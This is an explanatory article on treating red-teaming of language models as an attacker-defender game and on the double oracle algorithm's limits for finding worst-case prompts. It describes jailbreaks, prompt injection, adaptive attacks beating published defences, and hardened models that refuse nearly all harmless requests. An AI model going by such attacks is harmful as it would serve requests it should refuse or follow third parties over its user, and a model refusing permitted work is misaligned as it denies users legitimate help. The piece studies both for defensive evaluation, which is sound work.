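# Can the double oracle method make red-teaming of AI systems converge to the worst case?

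## Red-teaming as a game between attack prompts and model parameters

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system to find inputs that make it behave harmfully. For a language model, the input is a text prompt, and most attacks are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives help it should refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads the text follows them instead of its user. Human testers used to write nearly all such prompts. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) describes automated red-teaming as an effort to replace this costly manual testing with algorithms that generate the prompts. The attacking algorithm is now often a second language model.

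In red-teaming, testers find attacks, developers retrain the model to resist them, the testers attack the new model, and the cycle repeats. The two sides act much like players in a game with far too many moves to list. One method for solving such games is the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003. It solves a small version of the game, adds each player's best reply, and solves again. A developer who could solve the red-teaming game this way would know how much harm the worst possible prompt can do.

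### The worst case and the average

Developers usually report red-teaming results as an attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that produce harmful output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this number as an estimate of a probability, which depends on a chosen distribution of attack goals and a chosen rule for counting successes. Change either and the number moves, though the model stays the same. Their test of Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta, shows by how much. An earlier study had sent the model 160 nominally harmful requests, sampled one answer to each, and counted 31% as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests, again with no jailbreak, but sampled 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting and counted a request as successful if any of the 50 was harmful. They got 83%. (The two teams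 used different automated judges, which they expect to agree in most cases.)

The worst case is the largest loss that any allowed prompt causes, and an average over prompts can hide it. If a model resists 9,999 of 10,000 test prompts and fails every time on the last one, the average attack success rate is 0.01%, but the model's worst case is as bad as that of a model with no defences. An attacker needs only that one prompt and can share it with others.

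Testing also gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A harmful output is what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". If some prompt causes a loss of 0.9, the worst case is at least 0.9. A failed search proves much less, because a better search might have succeeded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attack success rates first reported for most of these defences were near zero, but the adapted attacks raised them above 90% for most of the 12. For two of the defences, a benchmark's fixed list of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

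### The players and their choices

The attacker chooses a prompt *a* from an attack set *A*, the finite set of allowed prompts. The defender chooses parameters θ, the real numbers that fix how the model responds, from a parameter set Θ. The loss *u*(*a*, θ) is the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a model with parameters θ receives prompt *a*. The attacker tries to maximize this loss and the defender tries to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sets up red-teaming in essentially this way, with a separate AI model judging each exchange.

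For one fixed model, the worst case is the maximum of *u*(*a*, θ) over all *a* in *A*. The loss is an average over the model's random answers to a prompt, so it understates the risk from repeated attempts. If a prompt has a loss of 0.01, an attacker who sends it 392 times gets at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. If attackers can retry, a "move" in the game has to include the retries. The loss also excludes any harm the judge misses, so a bound on the game's worst case is only a bound on harm as the judge scores it.

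A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so the size of *A* depends on the vocabulary size and the prompt length. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) uses every string of a given number of tokens as its prompt set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a length of 20, that set contains 50,000²⁰ prompts, or about 9.5 × 10⁹³. Twenty tokens is about a sentence, and real prompts can run to thousands of tokens.

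Nasr and colleagues give the budget of GCG, a well-known automated attack that optimises a string of this length, as 500 steps with 512 queries to the model at each, or 256,000 queries in total. Even if every query tried a new string, the search would cover only about one in 4 × 10⁸⁸ of the possible strings, so nobody will establish the worst case by listing prompts. The search can still be useful without trying every string, because it uses information from the model about which changes help.

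### Mixed strategies and the value of the game

A game with two prompts and two models is enough to show the ideas. The entries below are losses.

| | Model θ₁ | Model θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt *a*₁ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Prompt *a*₂ | 0 | 1 |

The numbers are half those of a betting game in *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015), so that they fit the scale from 0 to 1. Model θ₁ fails half the time on *a*₁ and never fails on *a*₂. Model θ₂ never fails on *a*₁ and always fails on *a*₂.

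A pure strategy is a single choice. If the defender must commit to one model, θ₁ is better, with a worst-case loss of 0.5, compared with 1 for θ₂. If the attacker must commit to one prompt, they cannot guarantee a loss above 0, because for each prompt there is a model that resists it. So the loss is 0.5 if the defender commits first and 0 if the attacker does.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over choices, *p* for the attacker and *q* for the defender, and *U*(*p*, *q*) is the expected loss when both players draw at random. An attacking language model that writes a different prompt each time already plays a mixed strategy. For the defender, mixing means keeping several models and drawing one for each use. If the defender uses θ₁ with probability 2/3 and θ₂ with probability 1/3, prompt *a*₁ causes an expected loss of 2/3 × 0.5 = 1/3, and prompt *a*₂ causes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The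 expected loss is therefore 1/3 whatever the attacker does, which is lower than the worst-case loss of either model alone. Similarly, an attacker who sends *a*₁ with probability 2/3 and *a*₂ with probability 1/3 causes an expected loss of 1/3 against either model.

The two guarantees meet, and that is no accident of the numbers. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they meet in every zero-sum game with finitely many choices on each side:

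max over *p* of min over *q* of *U*(*p*, *q*) = *V* = min over *q* of max over *p* of *U*(*p*, *q*)

This is the minimax theorem, and *V* is the game value, here 1/3. The attacker commits first on the left and the defender commits first on the right, but with mixed strategies the order doesn't affect the value. The defender could publish the probabilities in *q* without doing worse, as long as the attacker cannot tell which model was drawn. The solution can still have a high value, such as 0.9, because *V* is only the best worst case that this set of models allows.

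A best response is a choice that does at least as well as any other against a given mixed strategy of the opponent. When each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Karlin and Peres prove that in a zero-sum game the equilibrium strategies are exactly the ones that guarantee the value of the game.

Large computations rarely reach an exact equilibrium, so it is useful to define an ε-equilibrium as a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. Suppose the attacker plays the optimal mixture above and the defender plays a slightly suboptimal one, choosing θ₁ with probability 0.6 and θ₂ with probability 0.4. The expected loss is still 1/3. The attacker can raise it to 0.4 by switching to *a*₂ alone, a gain of about 0.07, while the defender can gain nothing by deviating. The pair is therefore an ε-equilibrium for ε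 of about 0.07.

The gap, also called exploitability, is the total amount both players could gain by changing strategies. It equals the attacker's best achievable loss against *q* minus the defender's best achievable loss against *p*, which in the example is 0.4 − 1/3, again about 0.07. The gap is zero exactly at equilibrium. It is the number a developer would most like to have, because the game value always lies between these two losses. A gap of 0.07 therefore means that the defender's worst-case loss is at most 0.07 above the lowest worst-case loss any defender in the game could achieve. But computing the gap requires the attacker's true best response, and that prompt is very hard to find.

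### Why refusal has to cost something

If the loss counts only harmful text, the defender can easily win with a useless model that refuses every request. This model never produces harmful text, so it scores 0 against every prompt in *A*, and the game value is 0.

Training can drift toward this solution. Liu and colleagues compared their method with LLM-LAT, an existing way of hardening models. On one model from Meta's Llama family, LLM-LAT reduced harmful answers to almost nothing, but it also reduced compliance with harmless prompts from 92.4% to 0.4%. On a model from the Qwen family, compliance with harmless prompts fell from 94.8% to 55.2%.

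The remedy is to penalize needless refusals within the game. Liu and colleagues let the attacker send harmless requests that look suspicious, and the attacker wins the refusal part of the score if the defender turns one down. In the notation above, *A* then includes harmless prompts and *u* counts a needless refusal as a loss for the defender. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) rewards the defender for finishing its original task as well as for resisting the attack. But if the defender's task reward has no matching penalty for the attacker, the game is no longer strictly zero-sum, and the minimax theorem does not automatically apply.

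The size of the penalty for refusing also matters. If the defender in the two-by-two game can also choose a third model that refuses everything and loses *c* against either prompt, the optimal strategy depends on *c*. When *c* is below 1/3, the defender should always refuse, and the value of the game drops to *c*. The defender keeps using the useful models only when *c* is above 1/3. Setting the penalty therefore means deciding how much residual harm to accept for a model that answers questions, and that decision can't be derived from theorems about the game.

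### Attack, patch, repeat

In practice, most developers alternate between finding attacks on the current model and retraining the model on them, rather than solving a game. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a loop for Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. An automated attacker looks for prompt injections that work. OpenAI then trains an updated agent, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed, and releases it to users. OpenAI expects this to make attacks harder and more expensive, which is a reasonable hope, but it also writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

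This kind of alternation can cycle. If the developer starts the two-by-two game with θ₁, the attacker finds *a*₁, and the best model against *a*₁ is θ₂. The attacker then finds *a*₂, and the best model against *a*₂ is θ₁, so the process repeats. After each round of retraining, the developer measures zero loss on the attack just found, but the true worst-case loss moves between 0.5 and 1 and never reaches 1/3.

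Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that the same thing happens in a simple machine learning problem. The defender is a linear classifier, which sorts examples into two classes by a weighted sum of features, and the attacker may shift every feature by up to a fixed amount. Suppose a feature averages +0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class, and the attacker can shift it by 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker pushes the positive class's average down to −0.2. Retraining on the shifted data makes the weight negative. The attacker then pushes the average up to +0.4, and the next retraining makes the weight positive again. With enough such features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never converges. Yet the game has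 a Nash equilibrium, in which the classifier ignores these features and is robust. Language models are far more complicated, so the proof does not show that alternation fails for them, but it does show that convergence cannot be taken for granted, even when both sides play exact best responses.

A developer can avoid the simplest cycles by keeping old attacks in the training data. In the two-by-two game, if the developer trains equally on both prompts, the loop settles on θ₁, which has a worst case of 0.5. This is better than cycling, but it is still above 1/3 because reaching 1/3 requires a mixture of two models and the loop keeps only the latest one.

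The attacks can also be too narrow. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites an attacker that trained against a fixed model and ended up asking about stealing in 54.7% of its prompts and about killing in another 23.1%. Patching a model against those prompts covers little of *A*. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may refuse more prompts on a fixed list because it has memorised them. The paper's automated attacker remained effective after the target model had gone through safety training against an earlier round of its attacks.

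Even if the loop settles, the developer still has no measure of the worst case. If the search finds nothing new for ten rounds, there may be no harmful prompts left in *A*, or the search may be too weak to find them, and the test results look the same in both cases.

### What stands between the algorithm and the worst case

In a double oracle loop for red-teaming, an attacker searches over prompts and a defender retrains a model. Can this loop do better, and reach a state in which the worst possible prompt is known and its harm is bounded? The algorithm needs an oracle for each player, a procedure that returns a best response to the opponent's current mixed strategy. In red-teaming, the attacker's oracle and the defender's oracle are very different.

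Prompts are discrete, while model parameters are continuous. An attacker can't change a prompt by arbitrarily small steps, and changing one word can shift a model's behaviour abruptly. Jones and colleagues add that the prompts that trigger a given behaviour are sparse and that every query to a large model takes a lot of computation. But the set of prompts *A* is finite, so an algorithm that keeps adding new ones must eventually run out. The defender can adjust parameters in small steps that lower the loss, as in ordinary neural network training. But the set Θ contains infinitely many models, so the defender may never run out of new ones.

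The other is that the attacker searches while the defender trains. The attacker leaves the model fixed, tries candidate prompts one at a time, and can check the harm of each by running the model, but cannot check whether a worse prompt exists elsewhere in *A*. The defender changes the model's answers to all prompts at once, so fixing the answers to some prompts may make the answers to others more harmful, and each attempt requires a training run. Training also tends to stop at parameters that no small step improves, which need not be the best parameters in Θ. Both players therefore have only approximate oracles, and usually neither knows the size of the error.

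## How the double oracle algorithm works and why it stops in finite games

The double oracle algorithm comes from a robot planning problem in which both players have exact oracles. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), McMahan, Gordon and Blum consider a robot that has to cross a building to reach a goal while an adversary places sensors, such as surveillance cameras, to try to keep it in view. The robot has a map and knows what a sensor in any position would see, but it can't detect the sensors, so it has to choose a path without knowing where they are.

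The map is a grid, and the robot pays about 1 for each step to a neighbouring square. It pays 10 to 20 more for a square that a sensor can see, depending on how close the sensor is. The robot wants a low total cost and the adversary wants a high one. In red-teaming terms, the robot is the defender, with a path as its choice θ, and the adversary is the attacker, with a sensor placement as its choice *a*. (These costs don't run from 0 to 1, but nothing below depends on the scale.)

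A robot trying to avoid an adversary's sensors is easy to watch if it always takes the same path, so both sides do best to randomize. On a map of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University, the adversary could put one sensor in any of 4 places, facing any of 8 directions, for 32 possible placements. Its optimal mixed strategy put 99% of the probability on four of them. An algorithm that found the few important choices fairly directly could avoid considering most of the game.

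Best responses are easy to find in this problem. If the robot knew the adversary's mixed strategy, it could work out the expected cost of every move and then find the lowest-cost path across the grid. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, does this exactly and quickly, even though the number of possible paths is enormous.

### From one oracle to two

The direct way to solve the robot's game is to write it as one linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and give it to a general-purpose solver. This works, but it doesn't use the fact that half of the problem is an ordinary shortest-path search.

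McMahan and colleagues first fixed this with a single-oracle algorithm based on Benders' decomposition, a 1962 method that splits a large linear program into a small master problem and a subproblem. The algorithm keeps a list of paths. In each round, it solves the game in which the robot may use only the listed paths and the adversary may use any sensor placement. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the best path against the adversary's mixed strategy from that solution. If that path is already on the list, the single-oracle algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the path and starts another round.

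The weakness is that the computer has to store every sensor placement. If the adversary has two sensors and 100 places to put them, there are 4,950 placements. The algorithm can't treat the two sensors separately, because a square that both see may have no higher cost than a square that only one sees. Each placement therefore needs its own list of costs, one for every possible move from every square. On the largest grid in the paper, 32 such lists took about 236 of the computer's 512 megabytes of memory, so 4,950 would take about 36 gigabytes.

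The double oracle algorithm gives the adversary an oracle and a list as well. This second oracle is even more necessary for red-teaming than for the robot, because with only the defender's oracle, a developer would have to store every prompt in *A*. There are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens alone.

### The steps of the algorithm

Let *A*′ be the list of prompts found so far and Θ′ the list of models found so far.

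1. Start with any one prompt in *A*′ and any one model in Θ′.
2. Solve the restricted game, in which the attacker may use only *A*′ and the defender only Θ′. This gives a mixed strategy *p* over the listed prompts, a mixed strategy *q* over the listed models, and the restricted game's value *v*.
3. Ask the attacker's oracle for the prompt *a*⁺ that maximizes *U*(*a*, *q*) over the whole of *A*. Ask the defender's oracle for the model θ⁺ that minimizes *U*(*p*, θ) over the whole of Θ.
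4. Compare the upper bound *U*(*a*⁺, *q*) with the lower bound *U*(*p*, θ⁺). If they differ by at most a chosen tolerance ε, stop and return *p* and *q*.
5. Otherwise add *a*⁺ to *A*′ and θ⁺ to Θ′, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is a small linear program. The defender looks for the probabilities *q* and the smallest number *z* such that

Σ *q*(θ) *u*(*a*, θ) ≤ *z* for every prompt *a* in *A*′,

where the sum runs over the models in Θ′. Each new prompt adds a constraint to this program and each new model adds a variable, so the program grows slowly from a single entry.

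The two bounds in step 4 are what make the algorithm attractive for safety. The upper bound is the worst-case loss of the mixture *q* against every prompt in *A*, including the ones that are not on the list. The lower bound is the loss that *p* guarantees the attacker against every model in Θ. As for any pair of mixed strategies, the game value *V* lies between the two:

min over θ of *U*(*p*, θ) ≤ *V* ≤ max over *a* of *U*(*a*, *q*).

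The gap is the difference between the two bounds. The restricted value *v* also lies between them, so neither player can gain more than the gap by deviating from *p* and *q*. If the algorithm stops with a gap of at most ε, *p* and *q* form an ε-equilibrium.

McMahan and colleagues give a second stopping rule, to stop when both best responses are already on the lists. In *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020) prefer to use the gap to decide when to stop, because it shows how good the current solution is even while the lists are still growing.

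The gap does not have to shrink in every round. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a game with three strategies for each player in which the gap rises from 2 to 4 after the first round. Both players start with the first strategy. The second strategy beats it, so both switch entirely to the second, which loses to the third by a wider margin. A developer who stopped such a loop after a fixed number of rounds could end up with a worse defence than they had a round earlier. *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* (McMahan, 2006) deals with this by keeping the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound from any round so far, together with the strategies that produced them.

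### An example with two prompts

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1, and the attacker has two prompts, with losses

*u*(*a*₁, θ) = 1 − (1 − θ)² and *u*(*a*₂, θ) = 1 − θ².

At θ = 0 the model never fails on *a*₁ and always fails on *a*₂. At θ = 1 it is the other way round. The loop starts with *a*₁ and θ = 0.

In round 1, the restricted game has one entry, so its value is *u*(*a*₁, 0) = 0. The attacker's best response to θ = 0 is *a*₂, which gives a loss of 1. The defender's best response to *a*₁ is θ = 0, which gives a loss of 0. The bounds are therefore 0 and 1, and the only new choice is *a*₂.

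In round 2, the attacker can use both prompts, but the defender still has only θ = 0. The attacker plays *a*₂, and the restricted value is 1. The attacker has no better prompt in the full game, so the upper bound stays at 1. The defender's best response to *a*₂ is θ = 1, which reduces the loss to 0, so the lower bound is again 0. The algorithm then adds θ = 1 to the defender's options.

In round 3, the restricted game has two prompts and two models:

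| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | 0 | 1 |
| *a*₂ | 1 | 0 |

Both players now mix equally, and the restricted value is 0.5. Each prompt causes an expected loss of 0.5 against the defender's mixture, so the upper bound is 0.5. To find the lower bound, the defender's oracle has to check every θ between 0 and 1 against the attacker's equal mixture. The expected loss is

½[1 − (1 − θ)²] + ½[1 − θ²] = ½ + θ(1 − θ).

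The term θ(1 − θ) is zero at θ = 0 and θ = 1 and positive between them, so the lowest possible loss is 0.5. The gap between the bounds is therefore 0, and the loop stops.

| Round | Prompts | Models | Restricted value | Lower bound | Upper bound | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | *a*₂ |
| 2 | *a*₁, *a*₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | θ = 1 |
| 3 | *a*₁, *a*₂ | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | nothing |

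The restricted value goes from 0 to 1 to 0.5, so on its own it is a poor guide to the true value. Someone relying on it in round 1 would conclude that the model is perfectly safe. A red team that tests a model only on the attacks it already knows about measures something close to the restricted value.

Simple attack-and-patch training would cycle here too, between θ = 0 and θ = 1, with a worst-case loss of 1 each time. The best single model, θ = 0.5, has a loss of 0.75 on both prompts. To reduce the worst-case loss to 0.5, the developer needs a mixture of the models θ = 0 and θ = 1. Averaging their parameters instead would produce the single model θ = 0.5, which has a loss of 0.75.

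### Why the loop stops, and why it stops in the right place

McMahan and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to an equilibrium when *A* and Θ are both finite. The proof has two halves.

The first half shows that the loop stops. Suppose it stops when both best responses are already on the lists. Then every round before the last adds at least one new prompt or model. The lists start with one entry each, so at most |*A*| + |Θ| − 2 entries can be added, where the bars denote the number of elements in a set. The loop therefore stops within |*A*| + |Θ| − 1 rounds. In the worst case, the lists grow to include every prompt and model, and the last restricted game is the full game.

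The second half shows that the loop has found an equilibrium when it stops. Suppose that in some round *a*⁺ is already in *A*′ and θ⁺ is already in Θ′.

- Because *p* and *q* are an equilibrium of the restricted game, no prompt in *A*′ causes a loss above *v* against *q*. The prompt *a*⁺ is in *A*′, so *U*(*a*⁺, *q*) ≤ *v*.
- The attacker's oracle chose *a*⁺ as the best prompt in the whole of *A*, so it does at least as well against *q* as the mixture *p* does. That mixture causes a loss of exactly *v*, so *U*(*a*⁺, *q*) ≥ *v*.
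- The upper bound is therefore exactly *v*. The same argument with the players exchanged shows that the lower bound is *v* too, so the gap is 0.

Therefore no prompt in *A* causes an expected loss above *v* against *q*, and no model in Θ, and so no mixture of models, has an expected loss below *v* against *p*. Every defender strategy then has a worst-case loss of at least *v*, and the worst-case loss of *q* is exactly *v*. So *q* is optimal for the defender, *v* is the game value, and by the same reasoning *p* is optimal for the attacker.

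This argument depends on the oracles, because solving the restricted game establishes a result only for the listed prompts. The result extends to every prompt in *A* once the attacker's oracle has searched all of *A* and found no better prompt.

The first half of the proof gives only a weak guarantee in practice. For 20-token prompts, it shows that the loop will stop within roughly 10⁹⁴ rounds, plus one for each possible model. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) constructs games that have short descriptions but still take exponentially many rounds. The argument for using the algorithm is that, in experience, it usually stops much earlier.

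### What happened in the experiments

McMahan and colleagues tested the algorithm on the hall map, divided into grids of different sizes. They compared it with running CPLEX, a commercial solver, on the full linear program.

| Grid | Sensor placements | Full linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
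| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 16 | – | 39.8 s | 17 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | – | 41.1 s | 15 |

The largest difference in running time was on the 135 × 113 grid with 92 placements, where the double oracle algorithm took 18.3 seconds and the full program took 8,713, about 476 times as long. That ratio overstates the algorithm's advantage, because CPLEX was running short of memory on the three middle problems. The two smallest problems are probably a fairer comparison, and on those the double oracle algorithm was 12 and 30 times faster. The full program was not run on the largest grid. The double oracle algorithm also beat the single-oracle version on all seven problems, with the widest margins on problems with many sensor placements.

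The number of rounds is more relevant to red-teaming than the times are. With 32 sensor placements, the algorithm needed 15, 14 and 15 rounds on the three grids tested, although the largest grid has 25 times as many squares as the smallest and vastly more paths. With 328 placements on the smallest grid, it needed 47. In this problem, the number of rounds increased with the number of placements but barely changed with the number of paths. McMahan and colleagues suggest this is because most paths, such as those that go in loops or far out of the robot's way, are never worth considering. Most strings of tokens are presumably useless to an attacker too. But seven runs on one map are weak evidence for any general rule, even though McMahan and colleagues report similar results on other maps.

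Later work found the same pattern in other planning games. Horčík, Torralba and colleagues, in *Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games* (2022), used the algorithm to plan a ranger's patrols in a wildlife park where a poacher sets a snare. With their best planning software, they solved 85 of 90 such problems within half an hour each. In one run they describe in detail, the loop stopped after 54 rounds, and the equilibrium mixed 14 patrols for the ranger and 15 choices for the poacher.

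In that run, the lower bound stayed low for many rounds because the ranger could still find a good patrol against the few snare positions the poacher had used so far. The gap between the bounds started to narrow only once the poacher's list was varied enough. Meanwhile, the ranger's best responses took longer and longer to compute, since planning against a mixture of many snare positions is harder than planning against one. A developer might similarly find that retraining a model against a handful of attacks is easy and makes the defence look promising, but that the later rounds, against a broad mixture of attacks, take longer and determine the result.

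### What the proof depends on

The proof assumes exact oracles, exact payoffs and finitely many choices on both sides, and the robot's problem meets all three conditions. Dijkstra's algorithm is an exact oracle for the robot, and the adversary's oracle checks every sensor placement. The payoff is a sum of known costs along a path.

An inexact oracle can make the algorithm stop with the wrong answer. Suppose that in round 1 of the two-prompt example, the attacker's oracle misses *a*₂ and returns *a*₁. Neither list grows, both computed bounds are 0, and the loop stops. The developer concludes that the worst-case loss is 0, when it is 1.

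A weak oracle for the defender leads to a poor defence but an accurate safety estimate, whereas a weak oracle for the attacker can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose the attacker's oracle does find *a*₂, but in round 2 the defender's training fails and returns θ = 0 again. Both computed bounds are now 1, so the loop stops. The developer correctly believes that this model has a worst-case loss of 1, but wrongly believes that no mixture of models could do better.

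The oracles don't have to be exact in every round. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) applies the algorithm to police checkpoints in Mumbai, where the attacker picks a route through the streets and the police pick which streets to block. The paper proves that finding an exact best response is NP-hard for both players, so no known method is fast on every instance. The paper's program could handle only the southern tip of the city.

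In *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks* (2013), Jain, Conitzer and Tambe extended this to Mumbai's whole road network, with 20,416 streets, partly by using quick approximate searches. If a quick search finds a choice that improves on the current solution, the program adds it. It calls the slow exact oracle only when the quick search fails, and it stops only when the exact oracles can't find a significant improvement for either player. The solution is still optimal to within a small tolerance, because the second half of the proof requires exact oracles only in the final round. Red-teamers can also use quick searches, but they can't run the final check because no one has an exact oracle for a large language model.

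The need for exact payoffs is a smaller problem, but a developer has to estimate each loss by sampling many of the model's answers. With 2,500 answers, the standard error of an estimated failure rate is at most 0.01. After 30 rounds the restricted game can contain 30 prompts and 30 models, or 900 pairs, and estimating all of them this precisely takes 2.25 million answers. If every estimate is within δ of the truth, each bound is off by at most δ and the gap by at most 2δ, so this error is limited, unlike the error from a missed prompt. Mistakes by the automated judge are worse than sampling noise because more samples do not remove them.

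The last condition is that both sides have finitely many choices. The two-prompt example does not meet this condition, because θ can be any number from 0 to 1, but the loop still stops. Both loss curves bend downwards, as does any weighted average of them, and such a curve always has its lowest point at one end of the interval. The defender's oracle can therefore return only θ = 0 or θ = 1, which makes the game effectively finite. A neural network's loss does not have this shape, and for infinite sets in general, Adam and colleagues can guarantee an exact equilibrium only in the limit of a run that may never end.

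## How many rounds the algorithm can take

Even with perfect oracles and finite sets of choices, the convergence proof does not rule out the loop taking roughly 10⁹⁴ rounds for the 20-token prompts alone. If each round of attack search and training takes a day, 100 rounds take a little over three months, and a million rounds take about 2,700 years.

Each of the slow games Zhang and Sandholm built is a simple machine that reads the two players' choices one bit at a time and then outputs the payoff. Each extra bit doubles the number of choices but adds only a few states to the machine.

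### Blocking one prompt at a time

In string guessing, the attacker picks a string of *k* bits and the defender tries to guess it. In red-teaming terms, each string is a prompt, and each model the defender can choose blocks exactly one prompt. The loss is 0 if the attacker sends the blocked prompt and 1 otherwise.

With *N* = 2ᵏ prompts, both players do best by choosing uniformly among all *N*, and the game value is 1 − 1/*N*. No other mixture is exactly optimal, because the defender can block any prompt the attacker favours and the attacker can send any prompt the defender neglects. Both lists therefore have to grow to *N* entries. Each round adds at most one entry to each list, so reaching an exact equilibrium takes at least 2ᵏ rounds, or more than a million for 20-bit strings.

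The algorithm reaches an approximate equilibrium much sooner. Suppose both players start with the same string, and an oracle returns a new choice only when it beats every choice already on the list. The attacker adds an unblocked string, then the defender adds the model that blocks it, and so on. Once both lists cover the same *t* strings, the players mix equally over them. The attacker's mixture guarantees a loss of 1 − 1/*t*, while any string outside the list causes a loss of 1 against the defender's mixture, so the gap is 1/*t*. Reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 100 strings and 199 rounds, however long the strings are. In general, an ε-equilibrium takes on the order of 1/ε rounds.

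After those 199 rounds, the defender's worst-case loss is still 1, because every unlisted prompt gets through. But the developer has learned that no defence of this kind can bring that loss below 0.99, and can stop working on such defences.

### Climbing one step per round

Zhang and Sandholm's second game is hard even to approximate. Both players pick a number from 0 to *n* − 1, and the bigger number wins. A player who wins by exactly one scores twice as much as a player who wins by more. With four numbers, and the scores converted to losses between 0 and 1, the game looks like this:

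| | Defender 0 | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attacker 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Attacker 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attacker 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to pick the highest number. The best defence is therefore a single model, with a worst-case loss of 0.5.

The loop takes many rounds to find the equilibrium. If both players start at 0, the attacker's best response is 1, which causes a loss of 1, while 2 and 3 cause only 0.75. The defender's best response is also 1, by the same reasoning. In the next round both players play 1, and the best response for each is 2.

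Let *m* be the highest number in the opponent's mixture in any round. Any number above *m* + 1 beats everything in the mixture by at least two, so the attacker earns 0.75 by playing it. Playing *m* + 1 also beats everything, but earns the attacker 1 instead of 0.75 whenever the opponent plays *m*. The oracle therefore never returns a number above *m* + 1, and the highest number on the lists rises by at most one per round. With 2²⁰ numbers, the loop takes 1,048,576 rounds.

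The gap stays at 1, the largest possible, until the final round, when it drops to 0, so it can't be used to track progress. In every earlier round, both players play the highest listed number and the restricted value is 0.5. By moving up one step, the attacker could raise the loss to 1, and the defender could lower it to 0. A developer who stopped after half a million rounds would have a defence with a worst-case loss of 1.

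Starting from random numbers reduces the number of rounds by only a constant factor on average. Requiring a minimum improvement before adding a choice doesn't help either, because every step improves the player's result by 0.5. Mixing over the listed numbers in some other way wouldn't help, since the argument holds for any mixture whose highest number is *m*.

### Do real attacks form a ladder?

The bonus for winning by exactly one forces the single steps. Without it, every higher number would be an equally good reply, and the loop would be slow only if the oracle kept returning the lowest one. An oracle that chose among them at random would skip about half of the remaining numbers each time and reach the top in tens of rounds.

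For red-teaming to have this structure, the worst prompt against the current model would have to be only slightly more advanced than the last one, and prompts that break much stronger models would have to be less effective against the current one. This could happen if an elaborate attack designed for a well-defended model confused a weaker one, so that it failed to give a harmful answer. Retraining might also teach the model to refuse only the prompts it has seen, as in the memorisation that Hu and colleagues describe, so that a small variation works again.

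But the algorithm is only this slow if there is also a long sequence of attacks, each stronger than the last. If retraining makes a model resist a whole family of related prompts, each round gets past many attacks in the sequence. For the algorithm to take a million rounds, there would have to be a million defences, each of which stops all the weaker attacks and fails badly against the next one. That seems unlikely for language models, though even a few hundred rounds would be expensive.

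A developer could look for a ladder in data the loop already produces, because the restricted game includes the losses that late prompts cause against early models. In the bigger-number game, those losses are 0.75, while each prompt causes a loss of 1 against the model it was found to beat. If late prompts harm early models just as much as the early prompts did, the loop could have skipped rounds by choosing better among equally good replies.

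### Good mixtures can be small

String guessing needs an enormous mixture for an exact equilibrium, but near-optimal mixtures are small in every game of this kind. Lipton and Young (1994), in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that the defender can get within ε of the game value by choosing uniformly from a list of

ln|*A*| / (2ε²)

models, rounded up, where some models may appear more than once. For the 50,000²⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, ln|*A*| is about 216. With ε = 0.1, about 10,800 models are enough. Prompts twice as long double this number, and halving ε quadruples it.

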